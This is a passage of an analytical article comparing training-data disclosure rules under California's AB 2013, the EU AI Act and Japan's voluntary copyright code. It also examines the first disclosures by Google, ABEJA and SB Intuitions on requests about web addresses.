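California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to publish documentation about any generative AI system released since the start of 2022 that they make available to Californians, even for free. The text reproduced by AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, lists twelve items for this documentation, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, the dates of collection, and whether the developer bought or licensed the data.

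Developers must also disclose whether the datasets contain anything protected by copyright. For a system trained on the open web, the answer will almost always be yes, so an individual artist learns nothing new from it. The law does not expressly require developers to disclose crawler names, lists of domains or how they treat robots.txt.

According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), OpenAI and xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, both published descriptions of their data in broad categories. OpenAI's description covers all its systems together, lists sources such as public material, data from partners, information from users and synthetic data, and says collection began in about 2018.

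California's AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. Popular AI reports that a legislative analysis identified the state's Unfair Competition Law as a likely way to enforce it, and that the state's Justice Department has asked for money to do so. AB 2013 also has no provisions on trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*.

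xAI is challenging the law in federal court. It argues that California is forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, that the law is too vague, and that compulsory disclosure of trade secrets amounts to taking its property. In March 2026 a judge refused to block enforcement against xAI while the case continues. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), the judge criticised the company's reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals". The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November. The disclosure duty still applies in the meantime.

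California's law has a different purpose from the EU's. In defending it, the state argues that summaries help people compare AI systems and judge where their biases might come from. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), about a brief supporting the law, likewise emphasises informed choices by consumers and citizens. A summary may also give an artist a useful lead, but the state's case does not depend on that.

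California also could not have paired its summary with a new training exception or an opt-out, because federal law governs copyright. Developers rely on fair use, which gives owners no formal opt-out. One federal judge held that Meta's training on books was fair use, but the plaintiffs asked for permission to appeal, citing conflicting rulings, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that a judge in a separate case over song lyrics called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery".

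American copyright owners who sue can get far more information through discovery than from AB 2013, though even discovery can produce doubtful answers. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that in one case Meta identified only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material, and the judge thought there were probably others. Japanese artists have no comparable procedure, so a voluntary answer under Principle 2 could matter more to them than to American claimants.

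### The three arrangements compared

| | Japan | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to train | Article 30-4, if there is no enjoyment purpose and the proviso does not apply | Data mining exceptions, if the developer has lawful access | Federal fair use, which courts decide case by case |
| Opt-out | None in law; the code asks companies to respect robots.txt | Yes, except for scientific research by certain institutions | None in law |
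| Public summary | Voluntary outline, or an explanation for not giving one | Mandatory, on an official template | Mandatory, covering twelve items |
| Individual requests | Voluntary answers about web addresses, for people with legal claims and for users | Voluntary answers about domains, which the Commission recommends | None in AB 2013 |
| Penalties for not disclosing | None | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None in AB 2013 itself; the state may use its unfair competition law |

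Suppose an artist opts her portfolio site out of data mining with a valid, machine-readable notice. A company's disclosure later shows that it copied the site to train a general commercial model. If EU law governs the copying, Article 4 does not protect the company, and she may have a claim even if the model never produces anything like her drawings. If American law governs, the company can still argue fair use. Under Japanese law, Article 30-4 would normally allow the copying despite the opt-out.

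In Japan, the disclosure could still support a claim over a model's output or a dataset, but otherwise its value is mostly commercial. In licensing talks, an EU publisher that has reserved its rights can offer permission the developer needs, while a Japanese publisher often has to offer something else, such as better-organised data, early access or permission to reproduce articles in a chatbot's answers.

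The EU's legal advantage has limits. An artist cannot enforce a reservation if the summary doesn't name her site and she has no other evidence of the copying. If the company trained its model in the United States, EU copyright law may not govern the copying. The AI Office could still act against a poor copyright policy, but that would not give the artist damages.

### Is the Japanese code less demanding?

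The EU template calls for much more information about training sources, especially domains, than the Japanese outline does, and offers less room to refuse. But the Japanese outline also covers output filters, training logs and material for RAG, whereas the EU template leaves RAG data out of its mandatory sections unless the model learns from it. The technology association CCIA was therefore only partly right when it complained that the draft code's disclosures went beyond existing transparency norms. It also asked Japan to recognise disclosures that companies make under internationally aligned frameworks.

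Japan's code also covers companies that only offer a service built on someone else's model, whereas the EU duty falls on the model's provider. A company could probably reuse much of its EU summary for the Japanese outline, but would have to add the items that the EU summary leaves out. Its Californian summary would be less useful because California doesn't require companies to describe their crawlers.

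Disclosures are easier to find in Japan than in the EU. The Japanese Cabinet Office's public list links to each participating company's disclosures. Maynard, who has collected EU summaries, notes that the EU has no official registry for them and that companies publish them in different places and formats.

### Does the EU have an equivalent of Japan's individual requests?

The mandatory EU summary has no equivalent of Principles 2 and 3, so a provider can complete the template without answering any individual artist's questions. ABEJA overstated the difference when it told the Japanese government that the EU had nothing like these principles.

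The European Commission's explanatory notice recommends that providers answer requests about domains missing from their published lists. A person with a legitimate interest, such as a copyright owner, could ask whether the provider scraped a domain and used protected content from it for training. This is close to the typical question under Principle 2, and neither European nor Japanese companies have to answer.

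More copyright owners can request information under the European recommendation, because they do not have to be preparing a lawsuit. The notice also does not require them to promise how they will use the answer. Japan's code has a more developed procedure, with rules on fees, delays and acceptable reasons for refusing. A European provider can ignore the recommendation without explaining why, whereas a Japanese company that accepts the code should explain any failure to follow it.

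An EU copyright owner can also complain to the AI Office. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, describes a public tool for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act. A report could lead to action over a missing summary, but the Commission has said that the AI Office will not check whether a provider used a particular work. To settle that question, the notice refers owners to mediation and the courts, including a right under EU law to ask a court to order disclosure of the origin of infringing goods or services.

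Principle 3 has the weakest European parallel. The Commission's recommendation covers people with a legitimate interest, but the notice does not settle whether wanting to avoid a future copyright claim is enough. A designer who asks whether an image generator was trained on a website showing a similar picture may therefore not be covered if they own no rights in that picture.

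## What have companies disclosed so far, and what may follow?

Five companies notified the Cabinet Office on 26 October 2026, the first day they could: ABEJA, Google, Truth-Science, By My Side Labs and SB Intuitions. Akinai compared their disclosures and found that the companies disagree mainly over Principles 2 and 3. SB Intuitions will answer questions about web addresses within limits, while Google and ABEJA will not answer them.

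The secretariat's list of 27 October contained only these five names. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and xAI were not on it. Their absence one day after opening was weak evidence that they had refused to join, especially as the secretariat had warned that adding a company might take time.

The first filings only partly support some panel members' fear that foreign companies would explain why they weren't complying instead of complying. Google did this for two of the three principles, but so did ABEJA, a Japanese company.

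### Google's disclosure

Google's document covers the generative AI services it offers to the public in Japan and the foundation models behind them, which are large general-purpose models that many services share. It goes through the items in Principle 1, refers to a public list of crawlers, and describes Google-Extended, a control that lets website owners choose whether Google may use their content for purposes such as training.

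Google-Extended is a name that site owners can put in robots.txt, not a separate crawler. Google fetches pages with its ordinary crawlers, including for its search engine. An illustrator who checks her server log can therefore see that Google visited her portfolio, but not whether it used the pages for training. If she has never blocked Google-Extended in her robots.txt file, she has not used the control Google offers against training.

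Google declines Principles 2 and 3 because, it says, disclosure by web address does not reflect current technical reality. It gives three reasons.

#### "The model does not store its sources"

Google argues that a foundation model is not a database of its training data and retains neither the original data nor the addresses. This is broadly right, although models can memorise some passages. But Principle 2 covers the data used for training, not what the finished model contains. A crawler needs a page's address to request the page, but whether the company can find that address later depends on what records it kept.

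Google-Extended further weakens this argument. To respect a website owner's choice, Google has to know at some stage before training which website a page came from. This suggests that the information once existed, but doesn't prove that Google kept it.

Neither the code's clause on training logs nor the government guidelines that the Cabinet Office quotes in a footnote specifies that a log must contain web addresses. The guidelines include the learning process among the things to record, but only within reasonable limits given the amount of data. A company could record its training settings, dates and dataset versions and still be unable to look up one page. The clause makes it fair to ask Google what records it keeps, and a description of the model does not answer that question.

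#### "There is no reliable way to answer"

Google also says it currently has no reliable way to tell outsiders whether it used material from a particular web address in training. This is a better argument, because a crawled page may not be used in training. Developers remove duplicates, filter out poor material and may use only a sample of the rest. The same text can also appear at several addresses, and different models may use different collections.

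Under the code, a requester typically asks only about the domain. Google could give a partial answer and add that it does not know whether a certain page reached the training stage. However, Google crawls much of the public web for its search engine, so if it said only whether it had crawled a domain, the answer would nearly always be "yes" and the illustrator would learn little about training.

Google's wording also leaves unclear whether answering is technically impossible or the company has no system for it yet. If it only lacks a system, it should give a timetable for building one, and Akinai points out that Google has not done so.

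In its January comments on the draft, the technology association CCIA raised a technical objection to "source-level attribution". If this means tracing an output back to the works that influenced it, it is much harder than the task in Principle 2. That task is to check whether an address appears in a set of records, which can be done without explaining how the model produced a picture.

#### Trade secrets and security

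Google's remaining reason is that its answers could reveal trade secrets or safety information. The code supports this reason more clearly than the other two because it exempts such information. One answer may reveal little, but competitors could learn from hundreds of them which sites Google prefers or where it has bought data. A security risk is also plausible, because someone who knows that a site supplies training data could plant misleading text there to influence a later model.

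These risks are a better reason to refuse some requests than to refuse all of them. If Google told an illustrator that its data included her portfolio of sixty drawings, a competitor would learn almost nothing. Her pledge would also limit how she could use the answer. Under the code, a company should consider a request sincerely before relying on a trade secret, and a company that publishes a general refusal in advance cannot do that.

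### ABEJA's missing addresses

ABEJA's reason is that it does not have the web addresses from which its training datasets were crawled. It has published some of those datasets and asks people to search them themselves.

This explanation concerns the records that Principle 2 covers, unlike Google's argument, which is about the model. In April, ABEJA similarly told the panel that a company may be unable to answer because the data does not exist, and that people need to understand how crawlers work. ABEJA also argued that revealing specific training data could damage a company's know-how, but the explanation that Akinai quotes relies only on the missing addresses.

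The explanation does not make clear whether ABEJA deleted the addresses or never had them. If it deleted them, a creator might reasonably ask how it applied the clause on training logs. If it never recorded them, it could start recording them for its next model.

It is also unclear whether ABEJA has a list of domains, which would be enough to answer a typical request. A company might keep such a list without recording every page its crawler visited.

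The published datasets could be more useful to a creator than an answer about whether the company visited a particular web address, because she can search them for her own text. A novelist who finds a chapter of her book in one of them knows that the dataset included it. If she finds nothing, her novel may still be in the data that ABEJA has not published.

### SB Intuitions accepts requests

SB Intuitions, an AI developer in the SoftBank group, accepts the code for its Sarashina3 series of models and other products. It will tell copyright owners and users whether a web address is in its training or validation data, or among the sources of that data, but only as far as it judges reasonable given how it has stored and managed its records. The company has published a policy on the scope and approximate timing of its answers, and takes requests through an online form.

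This goes beyond the code's typical request, but the word "reasonable" leaves the company a lot of discretion. If the company tells most people that its records are inadequate, they will learn little more than they do from ABEJA's refusal.

SB Intuitions' offer also bears on Google's claim about technical reality, because it shows that a developer can agree to search the records it has without guaranteeing a complete answer. Google might find this harder, since its crawl is far larger and it would probably receive many more requests. But that is mainly an argument about cost, which the secretariat has said is hardly enough on its own.

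| Company | Questions about addresses | Reason or limit | What a creator can do now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Declines | Technical reasons, trade secrets and security | Check its crawler list and block Google-Extended |
| ABEJA | Declines | It does not hold the crawled addresses | Search the datasets it has published |
| SB Intuitions | Accepts | It answers as far as it judges reasonable | Submit an address through its form, if she meets the conditions |

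### No request has become public

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly reported a disclosure request under the code or a company's answer to one. Companies had been able to join for only about six weeks. The requests are also private, so the first useful answer may become known only when someone relies on it in court.

The code will be hard to evaluate because it calls for companies to keep records of how they respond to copyright owners, but not to publish how many requests they receive, answer or refuse. The secretariat's notification form doesn't include these numbers. The government can therefore count the companies that have joined without knowing whether they have answered any requests.

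### A shared signal for refusing AI training

Outside the code, developers are also changing how websites can refuse AI training. ITmedia NEWS's *AI学習への利用拒否をrobots.txtで一括指定へ OpenAIやGoogleなどが対応表明* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have announced support for a common robots.txt signal. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity, also said they would implement it. A website owner could then state a preference once instead of naming each company's crawler.

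*グーグル、AI学習拒否の共通シグナルをrobots.txtに2027年導入へ IETFで標準化議論* (Kuon, 2026) reports that Google plans to add a common signal for refusing AI training to robots.txt in 2027 and keep Google-Extended alongside it. The signal builds on discussions at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Google says the signal is consistent with requests from publishers and regulators and with the code of practice under the EU's AI Act.

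OpenAI and Microsoft support this signal although neither was on the Japanese list of 27 October, so a company missing from that list may still respect website owners' wishes. A common format would also ease panel member Tamura's concern that companies might have to obey any signal someone invented. But it would not create a legal opt-out from Article 30-4 or let artists find out what a company had already collected.

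### Follow-up and revision

On 23 October Digital Minister Furukawa told reporters that the government would check the notifications, follow up on them and update the code as necessary. Under the code, the government should consider how companies respond, how well the code works and what other countries are doing. The code sets no deadline for a review and no number of participants below which the government would turn to legislation. Some respondents to the consultation had asked for something similar, according to the Cabinet Office's summary.

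The outline in Principle 1 may change first. The code describes it as an arrangement "for the time being" and expresses hope that companies, copyright owners and others will develop a more internationally aligned approach to training data. That approach could make the outline more like the EU summary, which lists domains. It could also lead Japan to accept documents that companies publish elsewhere, which would save the companies work but might give creators no new information.

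Government purchasing might put more pressure on companies than the public list does. The Digital Agency is revising its guidelines on how ministries use generative AI, and Akinai reports that the agency has not decided whether to include material from the code. It hopes to finish by the end of March 2027, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化* (2026). If the revised guidelines include that material, an AI supplier may need a good disclosure to win a government contract. A ministry could still accept Google's explanation, so an artist might not get an answer.

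Two other ministries are updating the AI Business Guidelines, which the code quotes in its footnote on logs, and aim to publish the new version in late March 2027. The proposals that Nihon Jiji Shimbun describes mainly concern robots and AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. They include better logs where several agents work together, but no minimum period for keeping records of training data, so the new version may leave the code's log clause as vague as it is now.

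The same article cites a 2025 survey of companies in five industry associations, in which 81% knew of the voluntary AI Business Guidelines but only 46% used them. It also describes a certification scheme that the cloud industry association ASPIC set up in 2026. A third party checks whether generative AI services disclose facts such as which model they use and whether they train it on customers' input. A similar scheme could check outlines under the code.

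### Civil remedies and collective enforcement

In June 2026, before adopting the code, the government published its annual intellectual property plan. *Japan's 2026 IP plan moves AI copyright, piracy battles into growth strategy* (Sekiguchi, 2026) reports that the plan sets up work on stronger civil remedies and collective enforcement of rights, as well as the code.

Disclosure does not address the cost of suing over a single drawing. Higher damages could make more claims worth bringing, and collective action could let many artists share the cost of lawyers and technical evidence.

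Collective enforcement might also require a change to Principle 2. An illustrators' association that only wanted to check its members' websites would probably not qualify now, because it would not be protecting its own rights. It might qualify if a new law let it sue on their behalf, or if the government amended the code to accept requests from such groups.

Neither reform would help claimants challenge copying that Article 30-4 permits, because larger awards and group claims both still require proof of infringement. The plan also covers piracy, where infringement is often easier to prove, so the stronger remedies may be aimed mainly at ordinary pirate sites.

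### Will the revised AI law cover training data?

The government also plans to add penalties to the AI Promotion Act. On 27 November 2026, its AI strategy panel outlined a bill to strengthen the state's authority under the Act, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). The government wants to finish the bill soon and submit it to parliament.

The duty that Jiji describes would require providers of advanced AI services to take measures to prevent cyberattacks. Jiji suggests that the government has OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. It mentions no duty to publish training data, answer copyright owners or follow the code, so there is no sign so far that Google or ABEJA would face a penalty for declining Principles 2 and 3.

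The bill could still affect copyright indirectly, since investigations under the Act can also concern violations of people's rights. Officials might be able to demand training records in a serious infringement case if the bill attached penalties to investigations in general, but not if it confined the new powers to cybersecurity. Even with the wider powers, the records would go to the government, and an artist would need a separate right to see them before using them in her own claim.
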